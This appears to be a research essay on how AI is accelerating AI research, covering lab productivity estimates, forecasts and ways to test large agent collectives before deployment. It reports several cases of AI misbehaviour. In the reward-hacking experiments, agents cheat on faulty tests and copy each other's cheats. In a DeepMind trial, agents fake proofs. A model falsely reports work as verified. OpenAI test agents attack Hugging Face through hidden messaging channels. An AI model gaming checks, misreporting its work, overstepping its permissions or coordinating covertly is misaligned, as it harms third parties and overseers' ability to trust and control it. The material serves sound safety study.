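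METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, it estimated a slope ratio of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, making the later gains look too large, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the first explanation is right, 1.4 is probably closer to the truth.

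METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of that increase, and the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI therefore makes the lab 2 / 1.2 = 1.7 times as fast. METR's low and high figures for the pace give 1.2 and 2.1 instead. None of these figures measures how fast the agents would work without people.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. This counts against Naam's view that the returns from AI help are already shrinking fast, though a lab with only a few agents per researcher may not have reached the point where returns shrink.

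Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even seeing it might not settle the question.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its earlier models, those of July 15, were low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

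In early November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

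The disagreement is narrow, because METR's best estimate is almost exactly the doubling that Anthropic requires. A small change in the analysis could move the company to either side of the threshold. The threshold also concerns AI capabilities as a whole, while METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. If progress on open-ended research has been slower, which the shadow evaluations make plausible, the overall figure could be below 2. Still, Anthropic's measurements changed a lot in seven months. In April the finding was above-trend progress due mostly to other causes, and by November the company expected to cross the threshold soon.

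### Other explanations for the trend break

After METR's assessment came out, the blogger nostalgebraist offered a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, suggesting that Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for reasoning later than OpenAI did. Epoch AI found that the industry's best ECI scores began rising about 90% faster around April 2024, which roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. nostalgebraist points out that this acceleration came from OpenAI's models, while the scores of Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled.

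Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because agents weren't good enough yet. If a new training method can double the pace at one lab, it can presumably do so at another. METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI help influenced the acceleration in late 2025. A new method should raise the pace once and then hold it steady, as seems to have happened at OpenAI, whereas agents should keep raising it as they improve. Another year of models would help distinguish between the two explanations.

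dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a different break. The data also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. METR had argued against a jump alone. A jump with a smaller acceleration is harder to exclude, and it would put Anthropic below its threshold.

### A seven-fold break in OpenAI's training data

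Pretraining loss is an alternative to benchmarks for measuring output. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The *loss* is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower is better for both, and neither uses exam questions that a lab could train for.

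*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the loss of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from OpenAI's own code. It also proposes loss as a common basis for safety limits. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two lines to these results. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. By these lines, it fell more in the nine months to November than in the previous three years.

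That is a far larger break than any in the capability indices, but several things could exaggerate it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could hide some of the early improvement and make the later slope look steeper. The test text was also small, and Toby Ord suspected the shape of the curve was an artifact.

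A simpler explanation is that OpenAI caught up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use the chips it had accumulated. This would produce the sharp bend even if agents had contributed nothing. gw treats this as the default hypothesis, and it fits the record well, because GPT-5.2's loss was close to that of GPT-4, released almost three years earlier.

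OpenAI's models improved a lot during those three years, however. Most of the gains came from later training, which the loss doesn't capture. Kaplan (2026) noted this feature of the measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, when he published Anthropic's own loss curve in December. The ECI therefore sped up in 2024 while OpenAI's loss hardly moved, and the reverse happened in 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Until someone explains the gap, a lab could pass or fail an acceleration test depending on which measure of output it chose.

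### Separating compute, staff and AI

Even a perfect measure of a lab's output would not show what caused a change in it. A growing lab buys chips, hires researchers and gives them better agents at the same time, so many combinations of these causes could explain the same result.

The Cobb–Douglas formula from the theory section shows how much is left open. Suppose a lab's research output doubles while its staff grows by half, and let m be the factor by which AI multiplies the productivity of each researcher. Then

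2 = (1.5 × m)^a × C^(1 − a)

where C is the growth in compute for experiments and a is labor's share. The table gives the m that balances the equation across METR's range for labor's share.

| Growth in compute | Labor's share 0.12 | Labor's share 0.25 | Labor's share 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 11 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2.5 times | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.88 |

If compute grew by a factor of 1.5, the formula implies that AI made researchers 2.3 to 11 times as productive. If compute grew by a factor of 2.5, it implies that AI slowed them down, though it is more likely that some other assumption is wrong. To identify AI's contribution, an analyst has to know how much compute went to experiments, which labs keep secret, and how much that compute is worth compared with labor, which economists disagree about.

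The formula also treats the inputs as separate, although each affects the others. Better agents make an extra chip more valuable, which gives a lab a reason to buy more chips. Some of the growth credited to compute may therefore be an indirect effect of AI. Conversely, when people invent a training method that improves the agents, those people deserve part of the credit for the agents' work.

A lab could learn more by changing one input while holding the others fixed. For example, it could randomly give some teams twice the agent budget of others for three months and compare their results. OpenAI had an unplanned experiment of this kind with compute in 2026. On August 7, it restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class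 models fell by 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decrease.

These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in these workloads, and that total use fell by only about 2%. The researchers had found other work for the chips within days. A lab that lost its agents would also adapt, by hiring, dropping the projects that most needed agents, and giving the agents' chips to experiments. An analyst who measured the loss in the first week could therefore credit the agents with a much larger contribution than one who measured it a year later.

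## What researchers, staff and forecasters expect

In mid-2026, OpenAI had roughly one agent running around the clock for each researcher. Nobody has measured a lab with a thousand times as many, so most claims about one come from asking people to imagine it. Researchers, staff at AI companies and forecasters have given widely different answers.

### Thirty fast copies of every employee

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. Each imagined that 30 AI copies of every employee had taken over the company's work. The copies were as skilled as the originals and thought 30 times as fast, so together they did 900 times as much thinking. They ran on their own chips, and the compute for experiments kept growing at its usual rate.

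The researchers estimated how much faster one of their own past projects would have gone, then how long several years of normal AI progress would take.

| Researcher | Past project | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times as fast | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4–5; 30 years in 10 |
| 2 | 2–10 times | 5 years in 1.5 |
| 3 | 8–11 times, perhaps far more | 60 years in 3 |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3–4 |
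| 5 | No estimate | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1–2 |

Forethought sums this up as progress 2 to 20 times as fast. This implies that the researchers expected steeply diminishing returns, since 900 to the power of 0.10 is about 2 and 900 to the power of 0.44 is about 20. The exponent for copies alone would presumably be even lower, because much of the imagined gain comes from speed.

Their main reason was that experiments take time to run. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips. They disagreed much more about how much more research better thinking could get out of those chips. Researcher 3 guessed that better allocation of chips and staff would make a project 10 to 100 times as fast, while researcher 5 put the gain at 5%. One interviewee argued that companies already use their GPUs very efficiently. Another thought that human companies lose a lot to poor communication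 and to teams that pursue their own goals, and that copies with the same weights might avoid these problems.

Small experiments were another point of dispute. Coding time is what mainly limits them, so the copies could run many more. But some methods work only at scale. For example, training on human feedback works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2.

The researchers also disagreed about whether the speed-up would last. Researcher 1 estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times over three years of progress and 3 times over thirty, while researcher 4 estimated 10 times over three years and about 3 times over ten. The speed-up could shrink if the copies quickly use up the easy improvements, or grow if they find a new approach as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. One interviewee expected such an approach within 3 to 10 years.

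One researcher suggested that the company could organize the copies into a bureaucracy that solves problems better than any single copy can, then train the next model to imitate its output. A single copy of the new model would then be able to do what the whole bureaucracy could, and the next bureaucracy would start from that level. The growth models leave out this use of the copies.

The estimates come from only five people in Forethought's professional networks, and Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. The scenario also assumes that each copy has the same judgment as its original, but judgment is where agents did worst in the research trials. The estimates therefore describe a lab that has already passed a substitution test.

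The answers fit the theory. With METR's range for labor's share, the Cobb–Douglas formula turns 900 times the labor into 2.3 to 11 times the research output. But the fit is weaker confirmation than it looks, because METR describes its parameters as educated guesses based on other forecasting models and on asking around.

### What "four times as productive" could mean

Staff can report on agents they have used. In April 2026, Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive Claude Mythos Preview made them, compared with having no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. Anthropic did not publish the question's wording or the number of respondents.

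In a separate survey of 18 employees, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected both numbers would drop if it discussed the question with the respondents, as happened with the previous model. The two surveys are consistent, because a tool can greatly speed people up without being able to do their jobs.

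Anthropic concluded that a fourfold gain in productivity would make overall progress less than twice as fast, and that doubling the pace would take a gain about ten times as large. The nonprofit Redwood Research challenged both the survey and the conclusion. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that "four times as productive" could mean at least four things:

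- *Serial acceleration*: AI is worth as much to the company as having its staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without AI.
- *Parallel acceleration*: AI is worth as much as having four times as many similar staff without AI.
- *Current work*: last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.
- *Share of work*: AI does a large fraction of the work, such as writing three quarters of the code.

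Serial acceleration helps much more than the same factor of parallel acceleration. Redwood Research roughly guessed that serial acceleration was 1.55x, and believed that well-informed Anthropic employees would also give a figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x. If the true figure had been 4x, Redwood's median forecast of the wait for an Automated Coder would have fallen from four years to about 1.3 years.

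To convert serial acceleration into overall progress, Redwood Research assumes that about two thirds of AI progress comes from research and one third from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. If staff work L times as fast, then

speed of progress = 2/3 × L^a + 1/3

where a is labor's weight relative to compute. Redwood Research's best guess for a is 0.55, though it finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table adds 0.25, which is near the middle of METR's range.

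| Weight of labor (a) | Speed of progress if L = 4 | L needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 39 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

Anthropic's estimate seemed to imply that doubling the pace would take a 40-fold serial acceleration. Redwood Research was very skeptical of this, but the formula gives almost exactly that figure with METR's weight for labor. Redwood and Anthropic may therefore disagree as much about how heavily research depends on compute as about what the staff meant, and a better survey would settle only what the staff meant. Redwood asked Anthropic to publish its model or let outsiders review it.

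### Why self-reports are a poor measure

Surveys about AI's effect on productivity can mislead even when employees answer honestly, because AI changes which work people do. According to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*, Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025, who reported a 50% gain in productivity. But 27% of their work with Claude was work nobody would otherwise have done. Suppose an engineer uses AI to finish four weeks' work in one week, but without AI she would have skipped three weeks of that work as not worth the time. She can truthfully report a fourfold gain, although her project is hardly further along than it would have been without AI.

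People may also credit an agent with success before they find its mistakes. Anthropic looked for failures in 886 everyday uses of Claude Mythos 5. In 41 of them the model presented an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. In one case it described a revenue report to an employee as "verified end-to-end" without having run it, and the report failed when the employee first tried it. Someone surveyed after the model's claim but before the failure would have counted the job as done.

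Enthusiasm affects larger claims too. In the first weeks after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview, some said it had made major research contributions on its own. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. Anthropic checked only the positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody noticed.

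Even accurate reports from individual employees don't show how fast the lab as a whole is working, because an employee can see how fast her own task went but not what delayed everyone else's.

Experiments avoid some of these problems but have others. A METR study cited by the AI Futures Project found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Taken together, that study and Anthropic's survey give a possible range from almost no gain to a fourfold one.

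The AI Futures Project argues that even biased surveys can reveal a trend if the bias stays constant. Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of 1.25 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and 4 times with Mythos Preview seven months later. The gain grew from 25% to 300%, doubling about every two months, or about every three months if measured from the 50% gain of August 2025. However, the Sonnet 4.5 figure is the median for 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, while the Mythos Preview figure is a geometric mean for technical staff. A comment on *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes another survey, of 16 people who used Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimates ranged from 30% to 700%. Because individual estimates vary so much, a change in who answers could be mistaken for a change in the model.

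In June and again in September 2026, Anthropic judged that its latest Mythos model was not close to replacing its researchers, based mainly on employees' experience using it extensively in their own work. Anthropic says its automated research tests no longer help with this decision because recent models have exceeded the highest human scores on many of them.

### Dates for the Automated Coder

In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a median forecast of late 2029 for the Automated Coder, which could replace all of a lab's coders. His colleague Eli Lifland's median was early 2032. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved these medians to mid-2028 and mid-2030, largely because coding agents had improved faster than expected. Kokotajlo had thought that an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three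 years, but he also cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

The latest update, from August 2026, made the dates slightly earlier. It also added two ways of estimating them, from the revenue of AI companies and from the speed-up that AI gives programmers. The speed-up method is simple enough to follow by hand. If AI now makes programmers U times as fast, the gain above 1 doubles every d months, and the Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of X, then the wait in months is

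d × log₂((X − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo estimates that U = 2, d = 5 and X = 20, which gives a wait of 21 months from August 2026, until spring 2028. If U is 4, as in Anthropic's survey, the wait falls to 13 months. If U is 1.04, the bottom of METR's range, the wait is 44 months, until spring 2030. Uncertainty about how much AI helps programmers today can therefore move the forecast by about two and a half years.

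A reader of the update questioned the method, arguing that a large speed-up doesn't show that AI could write the code without people, just as tractors speed up farming but don't make farmers unnecessary.

Kokotajlo was somewhat more confident because all three methods gave similar dates. But the same forecasters chose the inputs for all three, partly by intuition, and they acknowledge that they could have favored their existing views without noticing. A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, thought the model's forecast was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

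### Dates for automating research

Thomas Kwa built METR's model in about 15 hours, and it has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032, and it predicts 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people slow it down. He can't easily test the model against the past because AI automated so little research before 2025.

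A lab that reached METR's milestone of 99% automation would still need people, because in the model the last tasks always require them. Research would stop if they left, so the lab would fail even adequacy, the easiest of Cotra's removal tests.

Cotra's own forecasts, from early 2026, do concern removal. On Planned Obsolescence, she expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years and parity a couple of years after that. She expected supremacy within another year, because at parity a company would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands. That last step depends on how much the extra copies add to research output. Under the models in the theory section, a thousandfold increase in workers could multiply output by about 3 to 32.

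Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives median forecasts for parity of early 2030 for Cotra and early 2031 for its author, Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt had just raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%, and warned that his views were still changing from week to week.

Anthropic predicted that powerful AI, the "country of geniuses", would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* rated this about 6% likely under a more precise definition.

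### How much depends on the definition

Forecasts for broad terms such as AGI can depend more on the definition than on anything else. The AI Futures Project mentions a 2023 survey in which AI academics' median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. Definitions of automated research differ less, and forecasts of it usually depend more on the choice of model and inputs. In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), for example, different forecasters put their own inputs into the same model and got median dates for the superhuman coder between 2027 and 2032.

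| What changes | What stays the same | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown without people: parity, or at most about 5% | Forecaster (Greenblatt) | 30% or 26% by the end of 2028 |
| Scope of parity: AI research, or the production of chips and power too | Forecaster (Cotra) | Early 2030 or mid-2032 |
| Forecaster: Kokotajlo or Lifland | Milestone and basic model | Mid-2028 or mid-2030 |
| Forecaster's inputs, in 2025 | Milestone and model | 2027 to 2032 |
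| One parameter of the AI Futures Model | Milestone and the rest of the model | 2028 to 2049 |

The parameter in the last row describes whether each doubling in the length of tasks that AI can do is easier than the one before. Kwa thinks the model is far too sensitive to it. Changing a model's structure can matter as much as changing its inputs. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, mostly because the group had changed how it modeled AI's contribution to research, and less because of new evidence.

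The gap between a forecaster's median dates for two milestones can also be longer than the wait the forecaster expects between them. Greenblatt's median dates for parity and for AI that beats top experts at nearly all mental work are about 3.5 years apart, but if parity arrives before 2035, his median wait for the second milestone is about 1.75 years. Each step has some chance of taking very long, and these chances add up, which pushes the later median back.

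Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecast dates have not moved closer together as more evidence has come in. When a reader of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) pointed this out, Lifland replied that the gap in years had stayed about the same and called this somewhat concerning.

### Judging collectives that nobody has run

People who know how research gets done can often foresee obstacles. In 2024 one of Forethought's interviewees warned that extra AI researchers might slow a project down by creating work for one another, such as reviewing each other's code. Two years later, hundreds of Cursor's agents had to wait for a single agent to approve their changes. But the interviewees' guesses about the size of such effects ranged from a few percent to a hundredfold, so they are better at predicting what might go wrong than how large the effect would be.

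In one of the few direct predictions about a very large collective, Cotra expected that if giant teams of the agents available in early 2026 replaced everyone in AI research, they would get "catastrophically stuck" within weeks. She was not certain, since tens of thousands of agents writing bad code might still make slow progress over several years.

Her record is a reason for some caution about such negative predictions. In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), she scored her January forecasts for games, event planning, video and mathematics, and found that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. She did not raise her odds for automated research to match, because she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, and AI does better on those. Running a lab is closer to the hardest planning task on her list, organizing a wedding for 100 guests,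 which as far as she knew no AI had yet done on its own.

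## How a collective could be assessed before it is deployed

Before releasing a model, a company tests it and publishes the results in a document called a system card. Nearly all of these tests examine a single agent, although the milestones concern thousands. Anderson noted in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* in August 2026 that only two tests in system cards involved several agents. One was a simulated business competition called Vending Bench Arena, and the other was a basic set of tests in the card for Claude Opus 5.

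A lab may also create a large collective before anyone has assessed it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), written after a workshop with researchers from AI companies, government and universities, reports that companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them. Anthropic's safety policy partly covers this case by requiring its regular risk reports to include any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research. But if such a model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, the company has 30 days after realizing this to publish an analysis, and the agents may already be at work.

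A developer has at least four ways to learn more. It could extrapolate from small teams, run a full-size team on a limited project, add agents in stages, or let agents run part of the lab without help.

### Behavior that appears only in groups

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows why testing one agent isn't enough. The study covers 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, and Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. Each agent had to write a program, but one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. An agent could honestly accept the failure or report the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that gave the expected wrong answer, which the instructions forbade.

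When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could open a shared record that showed their teammates' code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Agents could learn even from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that no honest program could pass.

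An agent's behavior before it saw an accepted cheat poorly predicted what it would do afterward. With no accepted cheat in the record, 9% of agents running GPT-4.1 cheated, compared with 17% of those running the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. With one accepted cheat in the record, 86% of the GPT-4.1 agents and 58% of the GPT-5.6 Terra agents cheated. A tester who looked only at the results without an accepted cheat would have wrongly judged GPT-4.1 to be safer. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

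Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of other agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Seeing a neighbor cheat may not explain the whole gap, since a problem that leads one agent to cheat may lead its neighbors to cheat too. But Vaid found the same pattern in the experiments that controlled what each agent saw. On the second problem, none of the other agents in the networks cheated, so cheating doesn't always spread.

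Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model and planted the first cheat, but in a Google DeepMind trial the first cheat arose by itself. Import AI (2026) describes 100 agents working together on 71 open problems in mathematics. One agent found that it could make a conjecture trivially true by redefining its symbols, and the trick spread to other agents through a shared library. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems less than an hour and a half after the start. Some agents objected but had no means of stopping the cheating. Judged by its number of accepted proofs, the collective would have appeared highly successful.

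Groups can also be less able than their members. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all shared favored the worse option, and each agent also had private facts that favored the better one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups running other Claude models did so only 17–36% of the time.

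### Extrapolating from small teams

The approach that takes the fewest resources is to test a few small teams and extrapolate to larger ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted their formula for effective team size to teams of two, three and five agents, then used it to predict the results for teams of 7 to 30. The average error was between 5.5% and 11.9%, depending on the model family. A standard power law fitted to the same small teams had an error of 32–41%.

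Some of those predictions were easy because effective size had almost stopped growing. Under the fitted formula, five agents debating multiple-choice questions were equivalent to 1.14 independent agents, and no number of them would be equivalent to more than 1.18. Small errors matter more where effective size keeps growing. For teams that corrected their own answers to word problems, the estimate of b, which describes how quickly correlation falls as a team grows, was about 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.29). If the formula's other parameter stays fixed, this range gives an effective size of 5.3 to 6.4 for 30 agents and 13 to 21 for 1,000. The range would be wider after a pilot that stopped at five agents, because this estimate used data on teams of up to 30.

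Even a perfect estimate of b would not be enough to predict how well 1,000 agents would do on a long project, unless the agents in the pilot also divided work, built tools and checked results.

Some group effects change direction as a group grows. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which pairs of agents each choose one of two words and score points if they match. For one pair of words, individual agents running Meta's Llama preferred the first word, but groups of six or more favored the second. A pilot with five agents would have missed the reversal. With another model and pair of words, group size still affected the outcome at about 10,000 agents. The researchers simulated the large groups from the models' recorded probabilities instead of running every agent.

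Flint and colleagues also found that above a critical size, the group always settled on the same word, and a mathematical model of an infinitely large group helped explain why. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) likewise reports that one type of curve described how agents follow a majority in groups of 20 to 500. Extrapolating from a pilot may therefore work well if the pilot is already above the critical size, but a small pilot can't show what that size is.

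Tests on small teams also tend to miss rare events. In one of Vaid's experiments, 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated even though the shared record was empty. If each agent had that chance of cheating independently, a team of 7 would have an 8% chance of containing at least one cheater, and a team of 256 would have a 96% chance. These figures are rough because they rest on only two cheaters. But if cheating can spread from one agent to the rest of a team, most large teams could end up with a problem that most small pilots would not reveal.

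A trend measured with one model may not hold for the next. Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build an online fantasy game. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed code changes accepted into the game fell steeply as teams grew. Newer models got most of their changes accepted, although Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined shared work with a high acceptance rate. The games were bad in every case, so a pilot that measured only accepted changes would not have shown the most important result.

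Tests of small teams are much better at revealing problems than at ruling them out. Another of Anthropic's tests used only three agents. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. With every model, agents began to sabotage one another, for example by locking each other's accounts. Mythos 5 agents eventually reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

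### A full-size team on a limited project

A developer can avoid extrapolating by running as many agents as it plans to deploy. Anthropic's weak-to-strong trial cost about $22 per agent-hour. At that rate, 1,000 agents working for 29 hours, roughly the length of the second Fermat run, would cost

1,000 × 29 × $22 = $638,000

This is only an illustration, because costs vary with the model and the task. A proper experiment would also need smaller teams for comparison. Running teams of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents three times each would cost about $2.1 million, 90% of it for the largest teams. That is about 0.01% of the $20 billion a year that the hypothetical lab in the section on definitions spends on compute.

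Longer projects are harder to test. Running 1,000 agents around the clock for 90 days would cost about $48 million, and by the end the lab might have replaced the model it was testing. A 29-hour trial is affordable, but it can't show whether a collective would drift from its task after a month.

Comparisons of team sizes also need to account for differences in what the agents searched. Anthropic had 45 agents with a shared forum look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. With Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. That is almost 13 times as many flaws, or three times as many per token. But about half of the team's flaws were in parts of the code that the separate agents had not been told to search. When Anthropic counted only flaws in the parts that both had searched, the two methods were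 about equally efficient.

Choosing a suitable project may be harder than paying for it. One agent shouldn't be able to finish it alone, the model shouldn't have seen the solution in training, and the tester must be able to grade the result. Formal mathematics can meet all three conditions, but it reveals little about open-ended research. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for generating research ideas or leading a research program. A realistic test would need a lab's code, data and records of past experiments. Companies keep these private, and a model may already have trained on any public substitute, so a lab may be the only organization able to build a realistic test of its own collective.

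*Distributional AGI Safety* suggests looking for tasks, across many kinds of mental work, that a group of agents routinely solves but none of its members can solve alone. The paper also recommends tracking how quickly the group becomes able to solve harder tasks, since there may be no clear moment when it becomes generally intelligent. But progress could also jump if someone introduces better software for dividing up the work. Cursor's two swarms ran the same models and got very different results, so an assessment should cover the coordination software as well as the model, and its result may no longer apply if either changes.

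A large trial can also do damage. In 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and about 700 agents eventually joined in, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Nobody had set them up as a team. Anderson explains that the agents found a hidden way to leave one another messages, and that at least one justified continuing on the grounds that its peers were doing the same. OpenAI had deliberately switched off monitoring for these tests. The UK's AI Security Institute also found Mythos 5 instances coordinating across separate test runs. Testers who want to study single agents therefore have to make sure the agents can't communicate with one another.

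*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests that in higher-risk fields, developers may have to test agents in a fully closed sandbox first. But a research collective without internet access or outside tools might perform quite differently from one that had them. For most purposes, *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends a partly open sandbox over a closed one. The operator monitors every channel in and out, and people check the agents' outputs before they affect anything outside the sandbox. The paper acknowledges that agents could produce far more than people can check.

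### Adding agents in stages

A lab could instead start with 100 agents doing real work, then move to 1,000 and later 10,000, as long as certain measurements stay within limits. It should set those limits in advance, because staff who have come to rely on the agents will be reluctant to remove them. Several metrics that Chan and colleagues propose would be suitable, including how often people miss defects in AI-written work, how often agents try to subvert the research, and what agents may do without approval.

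Chan and colleagues are particularly concerned about the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight a lab needs and how much it achieves. Suppose 1,000 agents each make two code changes a day, and the lab has enough reviewers to check all 2,000. With 10,000 agents and the same reviewers, nine in ten changes would go unread. AI reviewers could help, but Vaid's results suggest the lab might also have to hide the work those reviewers rejected.

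A stage without serious incidents can still be followed by frequent ones when the lab deploys more agents. If incidents are independent and occur at a rate of p per agent-day, the chance of seeing none in n agent-days is about e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so a lab that has seen no incidents can be 95% confident only that p is below 3/n. After 100 agents have worked for 30 days, n is 3,000, and the rate could still be as high as one incident per 1,000 agent-days. At that rate, 1,000 agents would average one incident a day.

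Smaller steps reduce this risk but take longer. If the lab doubled the number of agents every 30 days instead, each new stage would start with at most one expected incident every five days. But going from 100 agents to 10,000 would take seven increases instead of two, and the lab might have to start again whenever it introduced a much better model. The calculation also assumes that one incident doesn't make another more likely. If bad behavior spreads, the rate per agent could rise with the size of the group, and even small steps could lead to more incidents than the lab expected.

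The lab also needs a way to stop the collective. *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. They would respond to signs such as a sudden rise in messages between agents or one group taking an unusual share of the computing power. A mild response might slow down a few agents, and the strongest would pause all nonessential work. The operator also has to track every task that agents hand to one another, or parts of a stopped job may keep running.

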